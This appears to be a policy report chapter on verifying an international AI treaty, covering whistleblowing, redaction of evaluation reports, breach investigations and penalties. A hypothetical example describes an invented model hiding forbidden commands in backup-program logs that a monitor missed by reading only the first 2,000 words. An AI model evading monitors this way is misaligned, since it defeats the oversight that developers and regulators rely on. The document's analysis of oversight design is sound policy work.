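A whistleblower can be identified even if the reporting channel never leaks. If inspectors arrive two days after a report and ask for one particular log, the employer will look for the few people who knew about that log. When the danger is not urgent, the body could wait for the next routine visit, ask for several logs and interview the whole team. The delay would give a guilty developer more time to destroy evidence, so the whistleblower should have a say in whether to wait.

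### False and malicious reports

A report may be false because an employee misread a log, or because a competitor or rival state invented a breach to get inspectors into a laboratory. Suppose the global body receives 200 reports a year, of which ten are true. If its first review accepts 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, it will accept nine true reports and 19 false. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about eight true and two false. The body should therefore look for separate evidence, such as chip records or another witness, before treating a report as grounds for a challenge inspection.

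The reviewers would also need to know a lot about AI. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that if an office receives a report that a model has escaped its developer's control, it must be able to test whether the report is true. California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert for such work. A global body would need several experts, with access to models and computers.

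The legal standard for protection affects how many people report and how careful they are. Under EU law, whistleblowers need "reasonable grounds to believe" that what they reported was true at the time, so they keep their protection if they made an honest mistake. SB 53 has a similar test for protection against retaliation, but employees need only good faith to use the internal channel. According to the Institute for Law and AI, an employee could therefore use that channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her employer identified and punished her. A treaty should apply the same test to using the channel and to protection against retaliation.

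Someone who knowingly lies should lose protection, and a state that plants a false report should answer for it to the other parties. Neither rule will deter a liar whom nobody can identify. However, the body can use the inbox to ask anonymous sources questions that only a real insider could answer, and give little weight to reports from those who do not reply.

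## Publishing findings and marking what was removed

When the global body publishes a finding, most readers won't see all the evidence, because some of it will be secret. They can still judge how far to trust the finding if they know what is missing and how much depended on it. METR tried to give readers that information in November 2026, when it published an assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

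### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A company whose models help build their successors may advance faster than regulators can respond. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

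*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe that the acceleration was small. METR also relied on evidence that the public cannot see.

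The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. They also allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The report opens with this disclosure. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did so because the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers".

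METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says this table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though it found some hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

This kind of marking at least lets outsiders see where the gaps are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration can continue. He also takes METR to be hinting that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That may be right, but readers shouldn't have to guess whether the hidden evidence strengthens or weakens the public case.

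Readers cannot check how METR interpreted the redacted evidence. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

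### What the August risk report left out

On the same day, METR published a companion review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, having read both the public and private versions. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

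The public wording was compatible with an estimate of either 1.97 or 1.2. The difference mattered because a doubling of the pace is part of the test for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

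Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted assessment, but she concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed. A heavily redacted report can therefore still inform an important public argument. But a rule about redactions also has to cover vague summaries, because a company can use them to hide a close call without redacting anything.

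### How the practice developed

A year earlier, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and METR checked what Anthropic had removed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts with and without the redactions. METR found that the reasons Anthropic gave in public justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. So readers had a second opinion from someone who had seen the full text. When METR was the author in November 2026, no third party decided whether Anthropic's reasons were good enough.

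METR again had the unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026. Anthropic revised its report between 11 February and 3 March, so METR published a review of each version and listed the differences between the two reviews. It recommended the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. This is a useful precedent because a company could otherwise quietly rewrite a weak passage and leave readers unaware that an evaluator had criticised it.

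In May, METR reviewed a report from Anthropic, which had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey and internal tests, which it only summarized. Most of what was left out therefore did not appear as blacked-out passages. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

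METR's pilot study of four companies in early 2026 also did not mark every redaction. METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relations with the companies. The companies could not block publication, but any of them could have left the study without the public learning of it.

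### Why bank examiners keep findings secret

American bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on factors such as capital, management and access to cash, and write a report listing the problems it has to fix. By law, the rating and the report belong to the regulator. The bank may show them to its directors and staff and, under certain conditions, to its lawyers and auditors, but it may not publish them. Freedom-of-information law also exempts them from disclosure. The usual justification is that depositors who read a bad rating would rush to withdraw their money, which could bring down a bank that might have recovered.

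Regulators do publish some results. Final enforcement orders have generally been public since 1989. In 2009 regulators estimated how the 19 largest banking groups would cope with a deeper recession, and published each group's results from this *stress test*. Ten of the groups needed about $75 billion in additional capital in total. Publication calmed investors, who had feared worse, and a 2010 law required a summary of later tests to be published.

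Keeping supervisory findings secret can shield examiners from criticism as well as protect a bank. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve disclosed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Large depositors might have left earlier had they known. Secrecy is meant to prevent such withdrawals, but it also kept outsiders from asking why the examiners had not forced the bank to fix the problems.

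Banks complain that the Federal Reserve publishes stress-test results without fully disclosing the models behind them. Banking associations sued over this in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models. Critics of the proposal fear that banks will adjust their holdings to pass the test without becoming safer. AI evaluators face the same problem if they publish their test questions, because a developer could train its model on them.

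The main argument for bank secrecy does not carry over to AI, because a developer has no depositors who might withdraw their money, and news of a failed safety test doesn't make its model more dangerous. Two features of bank supervision are worth copying. Stress tests produce standard results for every large bank, so readers can compare the banks. A bank also doesn't own its examination report, so it cannot publish only the flattering parts.

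### Why medicines regulators publish trial reports

Since 2016, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, has by default published online the clinical trial reports that companies submit when they seek approval. The company marks each passage it wants to redact and explains how publication would harm its legitimate economic interests. The EMA accepts or rejects each proposal, and a company that disagrees can ask an EU court to stop publication. The company must also anonymise patient data.

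In the first year, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. Roughly 130 of those pages, or 0.01%, contained redactions of commercially confidential information. In 2020, the EU's highest court ruled against two companies that had tried to stop the EMA from releasing reports to people who requested them. The court ruled this way because a company has to show specifically how releasing a passage would harm it.

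In Canada, since 2019, most clinical information in an application for a new drug stops being confidential once the regulator makes its final decision. The exceptions are information that the company did not rely on to support the approved use, and descriptions of test methods that only that company uses.

Outsiders who have full reports can check the claims based on them, as happened with the flu drug Tamiflu. Britain spent more than £400 million stockpiling it, partly hoping it would keep people out of hospital. Researchers at Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent years obtaining the complete trial reports. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Because other researchers also had trial data, they could later do their own analysis, which reached a more favourable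 view of the drug.

The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and restarted only in September 2023. Researchers complain that companies black out too much, including details of side effects, to protect patients' privacy. Companies fear that rivals abroad will use the reports to win approval for copies of their drugs.

AI regulators would probably have to redact more pages than drug regulators do. A trial report shows whether a drug works without explaining how to manufacture it, and the company files the manufacturing details separately. With AI, the evidence that a developer is making faster progress may consist largely of details about its methods.

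### A procedure for redactions

The procedure proposed below combines rules from these regimes. It lets the developer propose redactions first, as the EMA does, but doesn't give the developer the final decision.

1. The evaluators write the full report in numbered paragraphs and file a cryptographic fingerprint of each one.
2. The developer has ten working days to propose redactions. For each passage it names one of the grounds in the table below and explains the harm. The home government can do the same for state secrets.
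3. The evaluators state whether the passage matters to the finding and, where possible, suggest a vaguer wording that would remove the danger.
4. A disclosure panel of three people decides within another ten working days. None of them may work for the developer, a competitor or the evaluators.
5. Either side has five working days to appeal, but only the disputed passages wait for the result.

If no one appealed, the report would come out 25 working days after the evaluators finished it. If people were in danger, the global body would publish the finding and a warning immediately, and the evidence later.

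| Ground | What the developer or government must show | Who decides | When the redaction expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | How a competitor could use the passage to build a better model, or build one sooner | Disclosure panel | After 18 months, or when the information becomes public |
| Dangerous detail | What attack or weapon the passage would help with | Disclosure panel, with advice from specialists | 90 days after a repair; yearly review if no repair is possible |
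| Personal data | Whom the passage could identify | Disclosure panel | Only if the person agrees |
| State secret | What kind of harm would follow, in a statement that a senior official signs | The home government | Review every five years |

States are unlikely to let a foreign panel release their secrets, so the home government makes the final decision on releasing them. But if the evidence no longer supports a finding of compliance once a secret is removed, the global body should publish that it could not confirm compliance.

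The public should always be able to see the finding, what the evaluators could and could not examine, which requests the developer refused, and how many redactions it proposed and how many the panel accepted. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer only a narrow right to redact, so that it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The companies in METR's pilot could withdraw unnoticed. To prevent this, the global body should announce each assessment when it begins.

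Each redaction would leave a mark in the text giving the reason for the redaction and its expiry date. The mark should always be the same size, because the length of a gap can reveal whether a two-digit number or a long name was removed. The report would also list every kind of evidence the evaluators used, including evidence they only summarised. This list would have exposed the omissions in the report that METR reviewed in May.

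Finally, the evaluators would tell readers whether the published evidence supports the finding by itself, whether it supports only a weaker finding, or whether the finding depends on the removed evidence. They would also confirm that no summary makes a close result look clear-cut. For example, the summary "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be misleading if the estimate was 1.97.

Somebody has to keep the full text until the redactions expire. The national authority and the global body could each store a copy on a computer with no outside connection, while the underlying data stayed with the developer. Staff would see only what their work required. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels and discusses the most sensitive models only by code name. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier this year and later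 probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. When a redaction expires, the global body would publish the paragraph, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint from step 1. As with a developer's commitments, each fingerprint would include a random number to prevent guessing.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose the evaluators finish the report on Developer A, an invented company, in June 2027. The panel then approves a different version for each group of readers.

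| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Global body | Evaluators ran the standard self-copying test 300 times on Model K, which made no working copy of itself. In 40 other trials, K hid forbidden commands in the logs of Larder, a backup program. The monitor missed six of them because it reads only the first 2,000 words of each log, which halves its running cost. Employee 14 reported this weakness in March, and managers postponed the repair. K did not cross the red line. Developer A's monitoring was inadequate. |
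| Governments | Evaluators ran the standard self-copying test 300 times on Model K, which made no working copy of itself. In 40 other trials, K hid forbidden commands in the logs of Larder, a backup program. The monitor missed six of them because (*removed: dangerous detail, until 90 days after repair*), which (*removed: trade secret, until December 2028*). An employee reported this weakness in March, and managers postponed the repair. K did not cross the red line. Developer A's monitoring was inadequate. The published evidence supports both findings. |
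| Public | Evaluators ran the standard self-copying test 300 times on Model K, which made no working copy of itself. In 40 other trials, K hid forbidden commands in (*removed: dangerous detail, until 90 days after repair*). The monitor missed six of them because (*removed: dangerous detail, until 90 days after repair*), which (*removed: trade secret, until December 2028*). An employee reported this weakness in March, and managers postponed the repair. K did not cross the red line. Developer A's monitoring was inadequate. The published evidence supports both findings. |

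Governments learn the name of the backup program because their own agencies may use it. The public learns it later, because an attacker could try the same trick at another company before anyone fixes the program.

Developer A would probably also claim that the sentence about its managers is a trade secret and ask to remove it. The panel should refuse, because no competitor could use the sentence to build anything. The panel should also keep the figure of six missed trials out of 40, even if the developer argues that it encourages attackers. The figure doesn't tell attackers how to get past the monitor, and readers need it to judge whether "inadequate" was fair.

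### Whether secrecy is worth the loss of scrutiny

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Withholding the first kind for a short time is easy to accept, because attackers can exploit a published weakness immediately, whereas most readers lose little by waiting for the repair.

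The second reason is stronger for an AI company than for most others. A drug company bears most of the loss itself when its trade secret leaks, but if a leading AI developer reveals how it doubled its pace, other laboratories may speed up too, including some with worse safeguards. The disclosure would then help produce dangerous models sooner, which the regime was created to limit.

However, nearly any fact about how a developer works could help a competitor a little, and the developer profits from keeping competitors behind. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions alone whether the developer wanted to protect the world or its market share. This is the main reason to let a panel decide what to redact. Under Anthropic's current arrangement with METR, the company instead keeps the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR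 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Developers mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing them privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the companies have less to gain from rapid progress and might weigh safety and speed differently. Publication also lets other experts judge the quality of the evaluators' work. She accepts that redactions and limited staff rule out complete openness, and notes that METR did not publish the prompts it used in its OpenAI investigation.

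Her last argument matters most when readers doubt the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These facts do not show that METR's conclusions are wrong, but readers who can't examine the evidence have little else to go on when deciding whether to believe those conclusions.

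Delaying publication can reduce the conflict between publishing evidence and protecting secrets. If competitors would discover a redacted training method on their own in 18 months, publishing it now would save them 18 months, publishing it after a year would save them six, and publishing it after 18 months would save them none. By then, the evidence would come too late to affect decisions about the model, but experts could still use it to check whether the evaluators had judged well. Evaluators who expect this check have a reason to be careful.

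When a decision cannot wait, a few independent specialists could read the full evidence at the developer's offices and publish whether they agree with the finding. The global body should choose at least one who has publicly disagreed with the evaluators, since readers with similar training and assumptions may miss the same errors. National legislatures may also want their own readers. Mowshowitz, for example, urges the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment.

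## Handling refusals and suspected breaches

In a hypothetical case, a developer owns a data centre with 100,000 chips and has told the global body that it only runs existing models for customers there. In March, the body's analysts notice that the site's power use no longer drops at night. The developer may have started an undeclared training run, or it may have found a large customer in another time zone. The body has to find out which without accusing an honest company, and it has little time. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, a training run at this site would pass 10²⁶ operations after 29 days.

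### From first sign to decision

Daley writes that if a regime discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it "provides information, not a warning". He wants a rapid challenge process and wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. He does not suggest deadlines. The deadlines in the table are a proposal designed around the 29 days.

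| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | Days since first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the inconsistency and tell the host to preserve its records | Analyst on duty at the global body | Same day | 0 |
| Ask for clarification | Head of verification | 2 days to answer | 2 |
| Gather further evidence | Head of verification | 3 days | 5 |
| Order an inspection | Director, unless three-quarters of the governing council object | 1 day, and 1 more to get inside | 7 |
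| Inspect | Inspectors | 3 days | 10 |
| Make a finding | Five technical assessors, none from the accused or accusing state | 4 days, including 2 for the host's reply | 14 |
| Choose the consequences | Council, from a list in the treaty; neither of the two states votes | 3 days | 17 |

Even at this pace, the analysts would have to notice the change within about 12 days of the run's start. The 20,000-chip cluster from earlier examples needs 145 days to reach the same total, so they could miss that run for four months and still act in time.

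The request for clarification should go to the developer and the national authority at the same time, so that neither can delay it. It should also be a narrow question, such as "What work explains the night-time load since 3 March?", which an honest developer can answer with a contract and a few records. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that American and Soviet negotiators began in 1972 to include joint commissions for such questions in their treaties. A private exchange lets a state correct a mistake without admitting it publicly.

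If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the head of verification can compare the site's register of chip use with other data, ask for proofs of a random sample of replies, and look for witnesses. Scher suggests paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives its own informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which would matter most if the government itself ordered the breach.

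Seventeen days is too long if the run is nearly finished when somebody notices it. The national authority should therefore stop any training at the site once the director orders an inspection. In this example, it could do so by limiting the data that groups of chips send each other, as described earlier. A large training run would stall, but customers would still get their answers, so an honest developer would lose little.

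A pause is more expensive when the developer has declared a training run and the dispute is about its size. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, and the global body should cover that cost when a suspicion proves wrong. Letting the run continue is worse, because nobody can recall a finished model once it has been copied, and copying a one-terabyte model out of the building takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection.

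### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the global body monitors 200 sites and one of them is cheating. Its check catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags only 5% of honest sites. That sounds like a good check, but it will flag about ten of the 199 honest sites, so an alarm is right only about 8% of the time:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 199 × 0.05) ≈ 0.08

The body can make alarms more reliable by requiring a second, independent check to agree with the first. If the second check is equally accurate, about 62% of alarms are correct, but the chance of catching the cheat falls to 81%.

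| When the body raises an alarm | Chance of catching the cheat | Honest sites flagged, on average | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the site | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| At least one of two checks flags it | 99% | 19 | 5% |
| Both of two checks flag it | 81% | 0.5 | 62% |
| All of three checks flag it | 73% | 0.02 | 97% |

How sure the body needs to be depends on what it does next. If *p* is the chance that a site is cheating, *B* the benefit of acting against a cheat and *C* the cost of acting against an honest site, acting is worthwhile when:

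p > C ÷ (B + C)

A polite question causes almost no trouble. If finding a cheat is worth 100 times the trouble of a needless question, the body should ask whenever the chance of cheating exceeds 1%, and a single alarm easily justifies a question. If finding a cheat is worth ten times the trouble of a needless inspection, the body should inspect when the chance exceeds about 9%. A single alarm falls just short of that threshold, but two that agree are more than enough.

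Before publicly accusing a state, however, the body should wait for the inspection, because a false accusation damages the state's reputation and makes it less willing to cooperate next time. At 62%, more than one in three accusations would be wrong. The inspection is in effect a third check, and usually a better one. If inspectors confirm 90% of real breaches and wrongly report one at 1% of honest sites, a breach they report will be real about 99% of the time.

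If the body waits for this much evidence, it would catch the cheat only 73% of the time, so it should keep a site on its list for random visits even when the second check finds nothing. False alarms will also be common. If the body runs the first check every month, an honest site has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Developers should therefore expect routine questions, and being questioned should carry no stigma.

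This assumes that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. If one measures a site's power and the other its heat, a new cooling system could mislead both. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, two alarms together would be right only 14% of the time. A record of network traffic or an engineer's testimony would be stronger evidence than another electricity meter reading.

The calculation also depends on a guess, since nobody knows how many sites cheat. If 20 of the 200 did, a single alarm would be right 67% of the time. Governments that agree on the instrument's accuracy can therefore still disagree about a site. One that assumes its rivals cheat will regard a single alarm as near proof, while a more trusting one will regard it as a likely false alarm. A treaty can avoid some of these disputes by fixing in advance how many kinds of evidence each step requires.

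Scher similarly thinks that weak evidence could prompt a closer look. One example is a lie-detector test, which the CIA and the National Security Agency give all their staff, although scientists have not established that it works for screening. Another is an unexplained jump in a model's abilities, which is weak evidence because researchers cannot reliably predict abilities from the resources that went into a model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

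### Warrants and short-notice inspections

If a treaty also banned certain research, inspecting data centres wouldn't settle every suspicion, because much of the evidence would be in notebooks, laptops and private homes. Scher, whose list of 28 ways to check such a ban is the most detailed so far, proposes international search warrants for properties, files and computers. Even a secret project is likely to leave records, because researchers need to write down their ideas and experiments.

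He gives two reasons for making the warrants international. National police might go easy on their own country's developers, and foreign investigators might abuse their powers. An international judge could approve each search, with the host country consenting to the judge's appointment. Consent protects the host from a hostile judge, but a host that could withhold it during a dispute could block every search. States could avoid this by agreeing, when they join, on a list of judges who serve fixed terms and are assigned cases by lot.

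To prevent tip-offs, Scher would combine the warrants with short-notice inspections that the host may not refuse. He models these on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which no state has ever requested. A judge would want specific evidence before issuing a warrant to search an engineer's home, and should demand more than one alarm. The owner of a data centre can reasonably expect short-notice inspections on weaker grounds, because it is a commercial building in a regulated industry.

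Scher also proposes interviewing researchers and officials, possibly with someone from the researcher's own country overseeing the interviews to prevent misconduct. An engineer is unlikely to describe a secret state project in front of an official from that state, so these interviews would work better against companies than against governments. A more aggressive option is a sting operation, in which an investigator might pose as the organiser of a secret project to see who offers to rent out chips. This could deter brokers, but one state's agents would be tempting another state's citizens into crime, and few governments would tolerate that without a treaty explicitly allowing it.

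These powers are little use against a secret data centre, because a judge can't issue a warrant for an unknown address. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could misuse the powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That risk is a good reason to require a judge's approval, even when it delays action by a day.

### When a government cites national security

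In the opening example, the host government might reply that the night-time work belongs to its intelligence service and is nobody else's business. Under current law, it would often be within its rights.

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, and the act's preamble adds that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The act still applies if an army passes its system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, or if a company sells a system for both civilian and military use. But it doesn't cover a system that a defence ministry builds and keeps for itself, however capable the system is. The EU therefore has no procedure that a global body could borrow for such a case.

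The United States has gone further and kept its framework for testing commercial models secret. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The National Security Agency's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

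Only participating companies would see the details of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Other parties to a red-lines treaty would need the last question answered first.

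Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, is trying to get these answers in court. It sued on 1 September for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had then declined to produce key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, including the seven-page framework itself.

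Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down access to Anthropic's Fable 5, through what the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes as a closed-door process. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it broadly only after officials agreed, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The government soon lifted the export controls, though Fortune (2026) judged the remaining system to be essentially a licensing regime.

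Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers train for it and show attackers which weaknesses the government fears. These reasons don't obviously justify hiding the legal basis or the list of participants. Secrecy also creates a diplomatic problem, because if the US government used its classified test to accuse a foreign developer of crossing a red line, no other government could check the accusation.

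The export controls would also complicate inspections. Froman writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that they barred any foreign national from the models, wherever that person was. Most international inspectors in the United States would be foreign nationals, so Anthropic might have had to choose between breaking the treaty and breaking American law. States would need to grant inspectors standing licences when they join, because applying for one during a dispute could use up all of the 17 days.

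The episode also shows how quickly a government can act against a company on its own territory. A global body would have no such power and would depend on the national authority to stop a run.

### Four ways to treat secret sites

Treaty negotiators could exempt secret work entirely or choose one of three arrangements that give other states some assurance. No AI agreement uses any of these four options between rival states.

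| Option | What other states learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | A developer can move forbidden work into a military programme |
| Sealed declaration, opened only on challenge | The contents, but only after a challenge | The host may have sealed a false statement or left out a site |
| Inspection by a cleared joint panel | The panel's answer to one agreed question | Members may report to their own governments |
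| Adverse inference from refusal | That the host refused, which counts against it | An honest state with real secrets suffers too |

A full exemption is the easiest to negotiate but would make the treaty much less useful, because the most dangerous models may well be those that armed forces and intelligence agencies want.

Each month, the host would write a *sealed declaration* of how many chips a secret site has and what they did. It would keep the declaration in its own safe and give the global body only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. After a challenge, the host would open the declaration for the month in dispute. To hide how many secret sites it has, the host could file 50 fingerprints every month, most of them for blank documents. The host could still lie in a declaration, but it would have to commit to the lie before knowing what evidence others will find.

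A *cleared joint panel* could check whether the sealed statement is true. Daley suggests a cleared or jointly trusted panel for a related task, testing how well a monitoring system resists evasion. That panel would keep its methods secret and publish its conclusions with their range of uncertainty. For a suspected breach, the panel might have one member from each side and one from a neutral country. They would enter the site to answer a single question, such as whether more than 5,000 chips had worked together on one job since 3 March. The question should be one that the rival state's member can answer by tracing cables and reading a traffic meter, without looking at a screen.

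An *adverse inference* means treating a refusal as evidence of guilt. How much evidence it provides depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose the chance of a breach is 62% after two alarms, and nine out of ten cheats would refuse an inspection. A refusal raises the chance to only 65% if eight out of ten honest states would also refuse, but to 94% if just one in ten would. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, discussed earlier, misled Washington partly because Saddam Hussein had other reasons for it.

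The global body can learn more from a refusal if it first makes an offer that an honest state could accept. Every state would reject a demand for free access to its intelligence agency's computers, so rejection proves little. A state would find it much harder to explain why a neutral expert may not read a traffic meter. A workable rule would exempt no site and would require a sealed declaration for every secret site and a panel visit after a challenge. If the host refused even the panel, the body would announce that it could not confirm compliance, and the milder penalties would start. A refusal should never pause the process, because a cheating state would then refuse just to gain time to finish training.

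### Penalties for firms and for states

A penalty deters a company only if it outweighs the gain from cheating. If a forbidden run is worth $1 billion to a developer and the regime catches 73% of cheats, the fine has to exceed about $1.4 billion ($1 billion ÷ 0.73). California's maximum fine for failing to report, $1 million, is far below that. A national authority could also suspend the developer's right to run large clusters, which would hurt the developer more than most fines.

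Penalties for individuals may work better still, since a secret run needs the help of many engineers. Scher considers prison sentences plausible for people who carry out banned AI research. He expects a ban to cut such research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this estimate speculative. He also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned work is under way. American chief executives already must personally certify their companies' accounts and can face criminal penalties for false statements. Scher concedes that the employees' statements would not stop a highly competent adversary.

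Whether the state should also be penalized depends on its part in the breach. If a company deceived its government, and the government stops the run and prosecutes, the state has kept its side of the treaty. If the government ordered the run, it can't be expected to fine the company.

Daley mentions enhanced inspection and suspended market access as graduated consequences for states. The parties could add a ban on chip exports, since a state that has copied a forbidden model still needs chips to run and improve it. Penalties may have to remain until the state places its chips under closer monitoring, because inspectors cannot verify that it has deleted every copy of a model.

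The UN Security Council could impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem with the *snapback*, under which sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Egel and Vaynman cite it as an example of how treaty designers have learned to punish a violation without ending the agreement. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China called the move invalid. An AI treaty would need something faster, because the 100,000-chip site could complete its run in those 30 days.

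### Whether rivals would cheat anyway

Some sceptics think that no procedure can rescue an agreement between adversaries, and that friends reach agreements easily but don't need them. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Russia and China want to overturn it, so the two sides have no shared interest in stability. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, writes about nuclear weapons, but his argument applies equally to AI.

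Trachtenberg also argues that treaties burden the two sides unequally, because the United States tends to obey those it signs, while the Soviet Union exploited this and cheated to gain an advantage. After the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, Moscow carried out its greatest build-up of large missiles aimed at American forces, although American officials had expected it to see less need for large offensive forces. Russia later violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, and President Trump withdrew from both. Trachtenberg favours talking to rivals but not negotiating limits with them.

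Egel and Vaynman look at many of the same violations and reach a different conclusion. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and broke a later missile agreement by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. Neither agreement collapsed, and while these disputes were still open, the superpowers negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which they destroyed 2,692 missiles. Likewise, few states followed Syria in using chemical weapons, and North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lead to a rush of other states seeking nuclear weapons.

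A treaty can be useful even while a party is breaking it. American officials had doubted Russia's compliance with the Open Skies Treaty since at least 2010, yet flights under the treaty gave them important information about Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. They could share it with other governments without exposing their own spies.

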